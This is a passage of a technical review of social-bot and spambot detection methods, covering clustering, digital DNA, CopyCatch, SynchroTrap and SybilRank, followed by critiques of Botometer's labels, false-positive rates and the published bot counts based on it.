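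It then runs k-means, a standard clustering method, on the representatives. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program looks for k centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of representative i and dᵢ is its distance from the nearest centre. The program starts with k trial centres, assigns each representative to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the weighted average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. If a cluster has one representative at 2 with weight 30 and another at 5 with weight 10, its centre is (30 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 40, or 2.75.

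K-means assigns every point to a cluster, however distant, so it never produces outliers on its own. To use it to detect spam, the designer has to add a limit on how far an account may lie from its cluster's centre. Standard StreamKM++ also does not reduce the weight of older accounts over time, as DenStream does. It therefore adapts more slowly when ordinary use changes, but a sudden burst of spambots also affects it less.

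### The original results

Miller and colleagues report in their abstract that StreamKM++ and DenStream each had a recall of 99%, but StreamKM++ wrongly flagged 6.4% of normal users and DenStream 2.8%. Together, the two algorithms caught every spammer in the test and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal users. The paper's highlights give less exact figures of roughly 98% detection with false positives below 10% for each algorithm, and 100% detection with false positives below 3% for the two combined.

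If all the figures come from the same accounts, the combined system must have done more than pool the two algorithms' final verdicts. Flagging every account that either algorithm flagged would have misclassified at least 6.4% of normal users. Flagging only the accounts that both flagged would have caught at most 99% of spammers, so neither rule could have produced that last result.

Precision also depends on the base rate. The table shows what the reported rates would give at three base rates.

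| System | 15% spammers | 5% spammers | 1% spammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamKM++ | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| DenStream | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Combined | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

If 1% of accounts were spammers, more than two-thirds of the accounts the combined system flagged would belong to normal users. That might be acceptable for choosing which accounts a moderator should check, but not for suspending accounts automatically.

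Clustering can run on unlabelled accounts, which reduces the need for labels in training, but calculating these test scores still required labels.

### What has to be true for this to work

The method detects spam only if it lies far from normal use in the features the designer chose. The padded spambot in the example lies closer to the centre than the ordinary user, so no setting of ε would reject the spambot and accept the user. Adding a feature such as follows per day might expose it, but only if the designer thought of that feature and the spambot follows people unusually fast. Anomaly detection removes the need to label the next kind of spam, but someone still has to guess which features will differ from normal use.

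Adding features at random can make detection worse. If a spambot is unusual on one feature and ordinary on 125 others, the small differences between any two people on those 125 add up and can hide the one that matters. Cresci and colleagues rebuilt the detector, and in 2017 their version caught only about a third of social spambots. They blamed its reliance on text, since those bots' tweets resemble real people's.

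The method also requires normal accounts to be similar enough to enclose in clusters, but normal use varies a great deal on a large network. Someone who writes in Japanese, for example, uses few of the 95 ASCII characters and would fall far outside a cluster of English speakers. Harmless bots can look abnormal too. The designer can add clusters for such accounts if the starting sample includes enough of them, but each added cluster gives spambots another region in which to pass as normal.

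The starting clusters have to be free of spambots. Suppose a designer builds them from 1,000 unchecked accounts, of which 50 are spambots and 30 of those belong to one bot family. With a minimum weight of 5, those 30 similar accounts are enough to form a cluster, and the detector will then accept later members of the family as normal. StreamKM++ has a similar problem. It favours distant accounts when it picks representatives, so a small clump of spammers is likely to be represented in its summary and may get its own centre.

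Checking the starting sample by hand solves this but requires labels again, though only for people. Human behaviour is easier to sample than future spam, but a checker can still mistake a well-disguised bot for a person. The clusters can also become contaminated later, because each disguised spambot that a cluster absorbs pulls the centre slightly towards itself. An operator with enough accounts could gradually move the boundary this way.

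Koggalahewa and colleagues defined normal use differently, by whether an account's posts resemble those of others who use the same hashtags. Their program first uses k-means to separate users with a few interests from users with many. It then compares users in pairs and counts one as accepted by the other if their posts are similar across the topics they share. It classifies users accepted by most others as genuine and the rest as spammers.

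This method needs no labelled training data. Koggalahewa and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.9%, close to but no better than the best supervised classifiers they compared it with. It is well suited to detecting spammers who attach popular hashtags to unrelated adverts. A spambot that copies on-topic posts from real users would be harder to catch, and the majority rule works only where most accounts are genuine.

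### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns only from examples of normal accounts. One common type, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the training accounts and flags any account outside it. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each account's features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Once trained on normal accounts, it rebuilds similar ones well, so a large error suggests an outlier. Both types need training accounts that someone has labelled as human.

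*A one-class classification approach for bot detection on Twitter* reports an AUC above 0.89 across different types of bots, without using any bots in training. This is promising for detecting unseen bots, but it does not settle where to set the threshold. A designer who has data only from human accounts can choose a threshold that flags, say, 2% of them, but cannot tell how many bots it will catch.

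A thesis, *Anomaly Detection as a Method for Uncovering Twitter Bots*, compared one-class classifiers with binary ones, which learn from both humans and bots. The one-class classifiers had higher and more stable scores on types of bots absent from training, and the difference was statistically significant. The binary classifiers did better on types present in training. The thesis proposes using both, with one-class classifiers giving early warning of new bots and binary classifiers detecting known ones. *Scalable Learning Framework for Detecting New Types of Twitter Spam* describes a similar combination for single tweets. Its system first identifies known spam, then compares tweets with a model of normal ones to find new kinds.

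## Looking for groups that act alike

If a detector judges one account at a time, an operator can evade it by making each account look more ordinary, for example by padding its adverts with quotations. Group-level detection instead compares accounts with one another and looks for groups that behave more alike than independent people would.

An account that retweets a politician within minutes could belong to a keen supporter. Nearly 1,000 accounts that all do so every time, as the Rome candidate's bots did, are much harder to explain. Cresci and colleagues argue that a large enough group will leave traces of automation, however sophisticated each member is, because its members share a goal.

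Bots may also have to act together for financial reasons. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, point out that customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline, and that operators have a limited number of machines. Both constraints cause the accounts' actions to cluster. In one Facebook attack, 450 accounts uploaded photos promoting diet pills over a week, all from a few IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

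Several teams independently began building group-level detectors in 2012 and 2013. By 2018, according to Cresci, researchers were publishing more new detectors of this kind than detectors that classify single accounts.

### Digital DNA

*DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016) represents each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, called digital DNA. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) uses A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account that replied, tweeted, retweeted three times, tweeted, retweeted and tweeted again has the string CATTTATA. Twitter supplied at most 3,200 tweets per account, so a string has at most 3,200 letters.

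For every group size k, the program then finds the longest substring (unbroken run of letters) that at least k accounts share. The substring can come at a different point in each account's history. An index called a suffix tree makes this search fast enough for thousands of long strings.

Suppose the sample contains three bots, with the strings CATTTATA, ATTTATCC and TCATTTAT, and one human, with the string ACCATTCA.

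| Accounts sharing the run (k) | Longest shared run | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | CATTTAT | 7 |
| 3 | ATTTAT | 6 |
| 4 | ATT | 3 |

Adding a third account shortens the longest shared string by one letter, and adding the human's account shortens it by three more. The program puts the boundary of the suspect group at the steepest drop in length, so it flags the three accounts that contain ATTTAT and leaves out the human's.

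Real strings are long enough to make the difference obvious. Two random strings of 3,200 letters, with the three letters equally common, would typically share a run of about 14. In the Rome family, 400 bots shared a run of 774. When Cresci and colleagues mixed the Rome bots with an equal number of humans, the length of the shared run fell gradually as k rose, then dropped sharply just before k reached 1,000 accounts. In a similar mixture with the Amazon bots, about 400 accounts shared a run of roughly 1,750 actions, and the length dropped sharply as soon as k passed that number of accounts. A sample with several bot families may produce several drops, and the program can split the sample at each in turn.

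The strings don't include the text of the tweets, so posting stolen quotations doesn't help a bot hide. But detection still depends on what researchers choose the letters to stand for. When the team tried an alphabet based on content, with separate letters for tweets that contained links, hashtags, mentions or pictures, the Amazon bots no longer stood out from the humans.

Leaving out the content also makes some unrelated people look alike. Everyone who tweets but never replies or retweets has a string made entirely of As, so they all share a very long run. Related bots can also look less alike than they are, because one stray reply in the middle of a bot's run breaks it in two. An operator could exploit this.

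### A graph of similar accounts

In 2013, Ahmed and Abulaish published a method that compares totals instead of sequences. It describes each account by seven numbers concerning its links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, and calculates the distance between every pair of accounts:

d(i, j) = √[Σ_f (x_if − x_jf)²]

Here x_if is the value of feature f for account i. The method turns the distances into a graph in which each account is a point and links between similar accounts have larger weights. A clustering program then divides the graph into groups.

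The choice of clustering program turned out to matter a great deal. When Cresci and colleagues rebuilt the detector, the original program put all the accounts into a single cluster, whatever settings they tried. They replaced it with one called fastgreedy, which starts with every account on its own and keeps merging the two groups whose merger most improves a score called modularity:

Q = Σ_c [W_c / W − (S_c / 2W)²]

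W is the total weight of all the links, W_c is the weight of the links inside group c, and S_c is the sum of each member's total link weight. The score is high when the links inside groups have more weight than expected by chance. For example, two triangles of accounts joined by a single link, with every link weighing 1, score 0 as one group and 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36, as two groups, so the program keeps them separate.

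With this change, the method separated social spambots from humans almost as well as digital DNA did. That result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team replaced the clustering program after seeing the original fail on the same accounts. The seven features also measure what these particular bots did, and Cresci and colleagues doubt that the same features would expose, for example, fake followers.

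### Lockstep and loose synchrony

Facebook has tested group-level detection on a far larger scale. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, looked for sets of users who had Liked the same Pages at around the same time, which they called lockstep behaviour. A group is suspicious if it has at least n users and m Pages, and if for each Page j there is a time tⱼ such that

|Lᵢⱼ − tⱼ| ≤ Δt

for every user i in the group, where Lᵢⱼ is the time when user i Liked Page j. Each Page has its own time window, so a group that Likes one Page in January and the next in July still counts. In practice, CopyCatch also tolerates users who miss a few of the Pages.

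Finding the largest such group is too slow on a big network, so the program starts from many randomly chosen Likes and grows a group around each. It shifts the time windows to include more users, then swaps Pages to include more of those users' Likes, and repeats both steps.

This amounts to a rate limit on a whole group. Suppose n is 20, m is 5 and each window lasts a week. An operator with 1,000 accounts has 50 Pages to promote. All 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages. On any further Page, a twentieth Like within a week would complete a suspicious group, so each of the other 46 Pages can safely get only 19. The total is 4 × 1,000 + 46 × 19, or 4,874 Likes, instead of 50,000. The operator can add more in later weeks, but fewer than 20 per Page per week. A cleverer plan might produce more Likes. Finding the maximum is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz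 posed in 1951, and nobody had solved it in general when the paper appeared.

In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch had caught, and concluded that all of them involved deceit. Only five groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions had generated the Likes from real people's accounts, and the remaining four involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Lockstep behavior therefore shows that someone is directing the accounts, but not whether the accounts are bots. Appropriately, Facebook let the users keep their accounts, but removed some of the previous month's Likes and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month.

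CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can Like a Page only once. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap for actions that people can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. It records who acted, when, and from which IP address or on which target. Two users' actions match if they involve the same address or target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two users is the share of their actions that match:

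similarity = M / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ − M)

Here M is the number of matches, and Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of actions by each user. If two accounts each follow 10 people in a week, and eight of those follows match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. Two members of a cluster may therefore have little in common if a chain of similar accounts connects them. To reduce false alarms, Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts.

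In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. For each of the five activities SynchroTrap covered, security staff checked a random sample of the accounts and judged at least 99% to be malicious. Other defences already covered three of the activities, but had missed at least three-quarters of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught. Its recall is unknown because nobody counted the malicious accounts it missed.

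The paper also gives a theoretical limit on how many accounts can act on one target without detection. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the period. For one-hour windows over a week, that is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the limit offers no practical protection.

Other detectors compare the timing of accounts' activity over their whole histories. Cresci describes one that uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one series of events to fit another. Two bots with the same pattern of activity can then match even if one acts slightly later than the other.

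### Comparing one crowd with another

In *Strength in Numbers*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues assume that attackers who adapt can create fake accounts that are hard to detect individually. They therefore test whether a crowd, such as everyone who retweeted a politician, contains any fakes. The test compares the distribution of a property, such as follower count or join date, in this crowd with its distribution in a crowd that nobody has tampered with.

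The measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler distance:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of the suspect crowd and the reference crowd that fall in category x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Here is an invented example with three categories of follower count.

| Followers | Reference crowd | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% | 48% | 20% |
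| 100 to 1,000 | 40% | 41% | 70% |
| Over 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Distance from reference | 0 | 0.001 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the test would pass crowd A and flag crowd B as tampered with. It cannot identify which accounts in crowd B are fake, so an investigator needs another method for that. Many of the fakes probably have between 100 and 1,000 followers, but so do many real people in the crowd.

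Cresci and colleagues calculated the distributions of join dates and follower counts for their own collections of accounts. The humans' values covered almost the whole range fairly evenly, while the social spambots' values did not. However, groups of real users can also differ from the reference. If a party appeals mainly to students, its supporters may have joined the network later than most users, and the test would treat that as tampering.

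### Spreading trust through friendships

SybilRank doesn't require the fakes to do anything at the same time. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, assume that fake accounts have relatively few friendships with real people, because it takes effort to get strangers to accept a friend request. The program gives a supply of trust to some accounts known to be real and lets it spread. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so the new trust of account v is

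T⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾(v) = Σᵤ T⁽ⁱ⁾(u) / deg(u)

where the sum runs over v's friends and deg(u) is the number of friends that account u has. If this went on for long enough, every account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends, which says nothing about who is real. SybilRank stops early, while most of the trust is still among real people. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

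Suppose A, B and C are real people who are all friends with each other, and X, Y and Z are fake accounts that are all friends with each other. The only friendship between the two groups is between C and X. A starts with 12 units of trust.

| Account | Friends | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
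| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.17 | 1.39 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

After three rounds, the fake accounts are clearly at the bottom of the ranking. After many more, all six accounts would have the same 12/14, or 0.86, per friend, so the ranking would be useless.

The team tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were almost all of the lowest 50,000. Until then, Tuenti's 14 reviewers had relied on reports from users, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. SybilRank helps reviewers choose which accounts to inspect, but it does not decide which to remove.

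The method works less well when fake accounts make real friends, and *Íntegro* (2015) warns that they can win many through simple social engineering. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Facebook. Of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught, it ranked many near the bottom, but some in the middle or even near the top. The higher-ranked ones could have included hijacked accounts, whose friendships are genuine.

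Íntegro reduces this problem by predicting which real users are likely to accept fakes as friends and passing less trust through their friendships. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) uses the way people respond to friend requests, which differs between fake and real senders. Its detector had an AUC above 0.90 on new Facebook users who had sent only a few requests, but it needs labelled accounts for training.

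### Who can use these methods

An outside researcher could run digital DNA, the similarity graph or the distribution test on public Twitter data. The other three need records that usually only the platform has.

| Method | What it needs to see | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Recent actions of a chosen set of accounts | Individual suspects |
| Similarity graph | Links, hashtags, mentions and retweets of a chosen set | Groups of accounts, without saying which are bots |
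| CopyCatch | All Likes, with times | Individual suspects and the Pages they promoted |
| SynchroTrap | Timed actions, with targets or IP addresses | Individual suspects, in clusters |
| Distribution test | Join dates or follower counts for a crowd and a clean reference | A verdict on the crowd only |
| SybilRank | The whole friendship graph and some known humans | A ranking for reviewers to check |

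### Fans and activists

Real people act together too. Fans may agree to post a hashtag at a set hour, and campaigners may send supporters a message to copy. Cresci lists highly coordinated humans who look automated as an unsolved source of errors for group-level detectors.

One reply is that people also do other things. Suppose two activists each retweet 40 times in a week, and 10 of those retweets match because both were promoting the same protest. SynchroTrap's formula gives them a similarity of 10 / (40 + 40 − 10), or 0.14, far below the 0.67 of the two accounts in the earlier example. But if they had opened their accounts for the protest and retweeted only 12 times each, with the same 10 matches, their similarity would be 0.71. Other activity therefore protects established users much better than new users or those who focus on one cause.

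IP addresses can help, since supporters usually post from their own phones and homes, while an operator may run hundreds of accounts from a few machines. But a shared address is not conclusive, because some addresses in Facebook's login records had more than 100,000 users a day.

The evidence that false alarms are rare is much stronger for Facebook's systems than for digital DNA. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap searched the activity of real users, which must have included plenty of fan clubs and campaigns, and almost every suspect that staff checked was malicious. However, Facebook used strict settings, and its staff were checking the company's own system. Cresci and colleagues tested digital DNA on humans they had contacted at random, who had no common cause and so were unlikely to behave alike. The other accounts that had retweeted the Rome candidate, about 990 of them not identified as bots,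 would have made a much harder test. The results show that digital DNA can separate coordinated bots from unconnected people, but they don't show whether it can separate those bots from coordinated people.

The accounts behind the fake engagement that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought in 2025 also promoted unrelated things, from cryptocurrency scams to politics. Checking whether a group promotes unrelated causes may therefore help separate bots from genuine supporters. Supporters of a politician have no reason to promote the same obscure cryptocurrency within the same hour, so a group that does both is more suspicious than one devoted to a single cause. This check would miss bots that an operator keeps for one client, and it could also flag paid human workers.

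### Bots that leave no group to find

Group-level detection can't identify a bot that works alone, because there are no similar accounts to compare it with. Supporters of the approach reply that operators need many bots to amplify a message and would lose most of their influence by using only one. That holds for retweets and Likes, but less so for scams that reach victims through direct mentions, where one account can do harm by itself. Catching those scams still requires detectors that judge single accounts.

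Bots can also be missing from the sample. If a network had 250 million accounts, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 1,000 bots that worked for the Rome candidate. Cresci and colleagues found them by collecting the accounts that retweeted him. A researcher who uses digital DNA therefore needs to suspect where bots might be before using the method, whereas a platform can search everyone's activity.

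Small families are hard to detect even when they are in the sample. A few people can easily share a long run of actions, so the digital DNA curve starts high with or without bots. Ten bots among 5,000 people would produce their drop in that part of the curve, where it would be hard to notice. Facebook deliberately excludes small groups with its 200-account minimum. In a test on artificial data, a single run of CopyCatch also missed many attackers when their groups were barely large enough to count as suspicious.

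### Choosing the thresholds

All these methods require someone to decide how much similarity is too much. This is particularly difficult with digital DNA, because even the curve for an all-human sample has a steepest drop. Cresci and colleagues chose their cut-off points from the curves in a test where they already knew that half of the accounts were bots. A later version finds the drops automatically, but someone still has to decide whether the run before a drop is long enough to be suspicious.

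Cao and colleagues reply that SynchroTrap's settings at least have predictable effects. A longer time window makes more actions match, and a higher similarity threshold links fewer pairs of accounts. Operators can therefore start with strict settings and relax them until the false alarms become unacceptable. This requires staff to investigate a sample of suspects after each change, as Facebook's did. Most outside researchers can check only public profiles and posts, so they usually have to choose their settings using accounts that someone has already labelled.

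## The case that the labels and the counts cannot be trusted

Every detector described so far depends on someone deciding which accounts are bots, either to train it, to clean its starting sample or to choose its thresholds. Most outside researchers can see only public profiles and posts. Sceptics argue that these are too little evidence for that decision, so the labels, test scores and published bot counts may all be wrong.

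Wrong labels distort test scores in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose annotators label 100 accounts as bots, but 30 of them belong to people who tweet a lot. A detector that flags only the 70 real bots gets a recall of 0.70, while one that has learned the annotators' mistake and flags all 100 gets 1.00.

The doubt also affects work outside computer science, because social scientists and journalists use these detectors to count bots. Pew Research Center (2018) used Botometer to estimate that suspected bots posted two-thirds of the tweeted links to popular websites. Hays and colleagues note that the number of bots was central to Elon Musk's negotiations to buy Twitter. The company said bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, Musk said the share was much higher, and outsiders had no way to check.

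### How people end up labelled as bots

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined the sources of Botometer's training labels. In 2019 the largest group of "bots" was the honeypot collection, caverlee-2011. Its makers had called these accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them. Other accounts were included in the training data as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that laypeople labelled many of the rest from weak clues, such as a missing photograph or digits in the account's name.

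Politics can also affect how people label accounts. In *Disagree?*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were humans or bots. One subgroup was more likely to judge an ambiguous account to be a bot when it disagreed with them. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants who used detection software mostly did so to confirm an opinion they already held. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 619 people and found that partisan leanings explained systematic errors.

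These experiments tested ordinary users, not dataset annotators, so they don't measure how many training labels are wrong. But paid crowdworkers are ordinary users too, and they do badly at identifying social spambots even when politics isn't involved. The risk of mislabelling is greatest for datasets such as TwiBot-20, which started partly from politicians' accounts. It would be greater still if researchers used people's accusations that an account is a bot as labels. *You Are a Bot!*, by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, examines this idea as a way round the shortage of reliable labels.

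Neither "human" nor "bot" is the right label for some accounts. A person may write their own posts but use a program to schedule them, and a university's account may carry posts from both five staff and an automated news feed. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), who developed Botometer, acknowledge in *Botometer 101* that even experienced researchers struggle with accounts in the grey area between human and bot. They still use the labels as stand-ins for the truth because the datasets include many typical bots.

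### Rare bots and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, a good detector can produce a bad count. For example, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, run on 10,000 accounts, would be expected to miss 10% of the bots and wrongly flag 5% of the genuine accounts.

| Base rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 0.76 | 17.75% |
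| 5% | 450 | 475 | 0.49 | 9.25% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 5.85% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5.00% |

Precision falls as bots become rarer, and at a base rate of 5% the false alarms outnumber the bots. The last column shows the figure a study would report if it just counted flagged accounts. It never falls below 5%, even when there are no bots.

The share of flagged accounts that are human is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of humans that the detector flags. Yang and colleagues confuse the two when they describe a threshold at which 10% of the flagged accounts are human as having "a false positive rate of 10%". Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector flags 450 of the bots and 50 humans. Then 10% of the flagged accounts are human, but the detector has flagged only 0.6% of the 8,500 humans.

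Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the method behind such counts is circular. A lower threshold produces more "bots", so choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the study is supposed to measure. They add that Botometer's allowance for the base rate doesn't solve this problem, because the 15% base rate it assumes came from an earlier version of Botometer.

This overstates the problem slightly. If f is the share of accounts flagged, a researcher who knows the detector's recall and specificity can work back to the true base rate:

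base rate = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With 5.85% flagged, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to small mistakes. If the researcher believed that specificity was 0.97, the estimate would be 3.3%, and at 0.94 it would fall below zero. To know specificity that precisely, the researcher needs a large set of trustworthy labels from the same population, which the sceptics say nobody has.

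An example in *Botometer 101* shows that the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. It uses 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, they had posted a larger share of the Apple tweets, because many of the cryptocurrency scores lay around 0.6 while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

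### Politicians who score as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that were mostly easy to identify as human or bot. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. The bots came mainly from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots, most of which are openly bots. The researchers added a German-language set of 27 bots and a hand-labelled collection from Botometer's team. They requested a score for every account every day from March to early June 2019, and obtained 374,724 scores for 4,134 accounts.

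The scores, averaged over the three months, gave an AUC of 0.85. The AUC was 0.93 for telling US politicians from the new bots and 0.77 for telling German politicians from the same bots. To see what a social scientist would get in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76, taken from a published study of German elections.

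| Accounts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| German politicians and new bots | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In the first row, Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans. Precision was still poor because there were so many humans and the detector caught so few bots. In the second row, three out of four flagged accounts belonged to politicians.

The scores also changed over the three months. Of the new bots, 27% were above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as were 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the Americans. Botometer uses an account's latest 200 tweets, so the score depends on the account's recent activity. Two teams could count the bots among the same accounts a month apart and get different totals without either making a mistake.

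The low recall is weaker evidence than the false alarms, because a bot that posts generated art may have little in common with the spambots that Botometer trained on, even if a person can easily spot it. The good American result may also be misleading. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter above 0.5. When they repeated the test in May 2019, the figure was 0.4%. They suspect that the politicians' accounts were added to the training data as examples of humans between the two tests. In May 2019, Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

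### Detectors that contradict each other

Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three detection methods on five political discussions, and Hays and colleagues summarise the result as significant disagreement. Agreement about which accounts were bots would have been some reassurance. A 2022 benchmark by Alipur and colleagues, which Ferrara reports in detail, gives an idea of the scale of the disagreement. It ran Botometer and another public tool, Tweetbotornot, on the same labelled bots, with a threshold of 0.5 for both.

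| Labelled bots | Botometer flagged | Tweetbotornot flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Botwiki's self-declared bots | 99% | 99% |
| Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's bots | 87% | 69% |
| Pronbots | 90% | 2% |
| Bought followers | 80% | 4% |
| TwiBot-20 | 30% | 4% |

Botometer's developers list all of these collections except TwiBot-20 among its training data, so it has an advantage when tested on them. That advantage can be large. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried Botometer on Botwiki's bots in May 2019, before the version trained on them, it missed 61%.

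Tweetbotornot mostly flagged a subset of what Botometer flagged, so the simplest explanation is that one tool is weaker. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. DeBot, a group-level detector, looks for accounts whose activity is too closely synchronised to be human. When Echeverria and colleagues ran an early version of Botometer on a sample of DeBot's bots in 2018, it flagged fewer than 8%. Either Botometer had missed almost all of them or DeBot had wrongly flagged many human accounts, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

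Some researchers run several detectors to avoid relying on one. *Insights into elections* used Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter on tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections. Using several detectors can find more bots, but their false alarms can also add up. If three detectors each had a specificity of 0.95 and made independent mistakes, 14% of humans would be flagged by at least one of them.

### Opening the flagged accounts

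Gallwitz and Kreil also looked one by one at accounts that Botometer had counted as bots in real discussions. Studies of bots rarely report such a check.

Keller and Klinger (2019) reported that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties during the 2017 election campaign, or about 83,000 accounts. They did not share their list, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019. They found that 52% of followers who had tweeted at least once (270,572 of 521,991) scored above Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, five times the share reported for 2017.

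The pair sorted these accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. They checked when each account posted, which apps it used and how it interacted with other users, and judged all 109 to be false alarms. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum. Others had been silent for months or years. The sample also included a local branch of a conservative party that shared its Facebook posts on Twitter, and six users who had let a mobile game post their progress.

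The second case was a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020), who did share their list of 197,971 supposed bots, out of 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil checked every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in total. Eleven no longer existed, and among the other 121 they found 116 people or organisations with no sign of automation. Many used their real names and had jobs that the pair could look up. They included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had merely retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

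The remaining five used some automation. One belonged to a hospital doctor who used a scheduling service, another was a Dutch feed of research jobs, and a third retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None spread criticism of vaccines or fitted the usual definition of a social bot, an automated account that passes as a person to steer a discussion. Across both samples, Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 230 accounts and found no social bots.

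They cite two other teams with similar results. One checked a random sample of 500 accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine opinions and found that one was automated.

This is damning evidence against Botometer's precision in these discussions. The samples were systematic, and the labels for the named doctors and officials are about as certain as labels can be. But Gallwitz and Kreil also conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero, which their sample can't support. Finding none among 109 flagged accounts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 2.7% of all flagged accounts being bots, or about 7,300. They also didn't check any of the 251,000 followers that Botometer had rated human. The fivefold jump suggests that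 the tool or the procedure had changed since 2017, so their sample is only indirect evidence about the accounts that Keller and Klinger counted. In the vaccine sample, the 11 missing accounts could have been bots that Twitter had removed.

Gallwitz and Kreil's argument also counts against their own method, because if outsiders can't reliably recognise a bot from its profile and posts, they can't reliably rule one out either. An inspector who saw only one of the Rome candidate's bots in a sample might well have judged it human. Gallwitz and Kreil write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, but the Rome family seems to be one.

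### The tool-makers' reply

In a survey, Ferrara concludes that machine-learning bot detection is "a valid scientific tool" and that Botometer is the most accurate of the public detectors assessed, with accuracy usually above 80%. Ferrara, who was the trial expert on spam and false accounts in the lawsuit between Twitter and Musk, advises researchers to always double-check results by hand. Ferrara puts spam accounts at about 12.5% of Twitter, and argues that the estimates are reliable because different studies reached similar figures.

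Agreement of this kind proves little when the studies share a tool. Five of the seven that Ferrara tabulates used Botometer, and any error in it would bias them all in the same direction. The table also misleadingly lists 99.4% as the accuracy or confidence of a study of the 2018 midterms. The figure has a different meaning in the passage that Ferrara quotes, where Twitter suspended 99.4% of the accounts that Botometer could not score.

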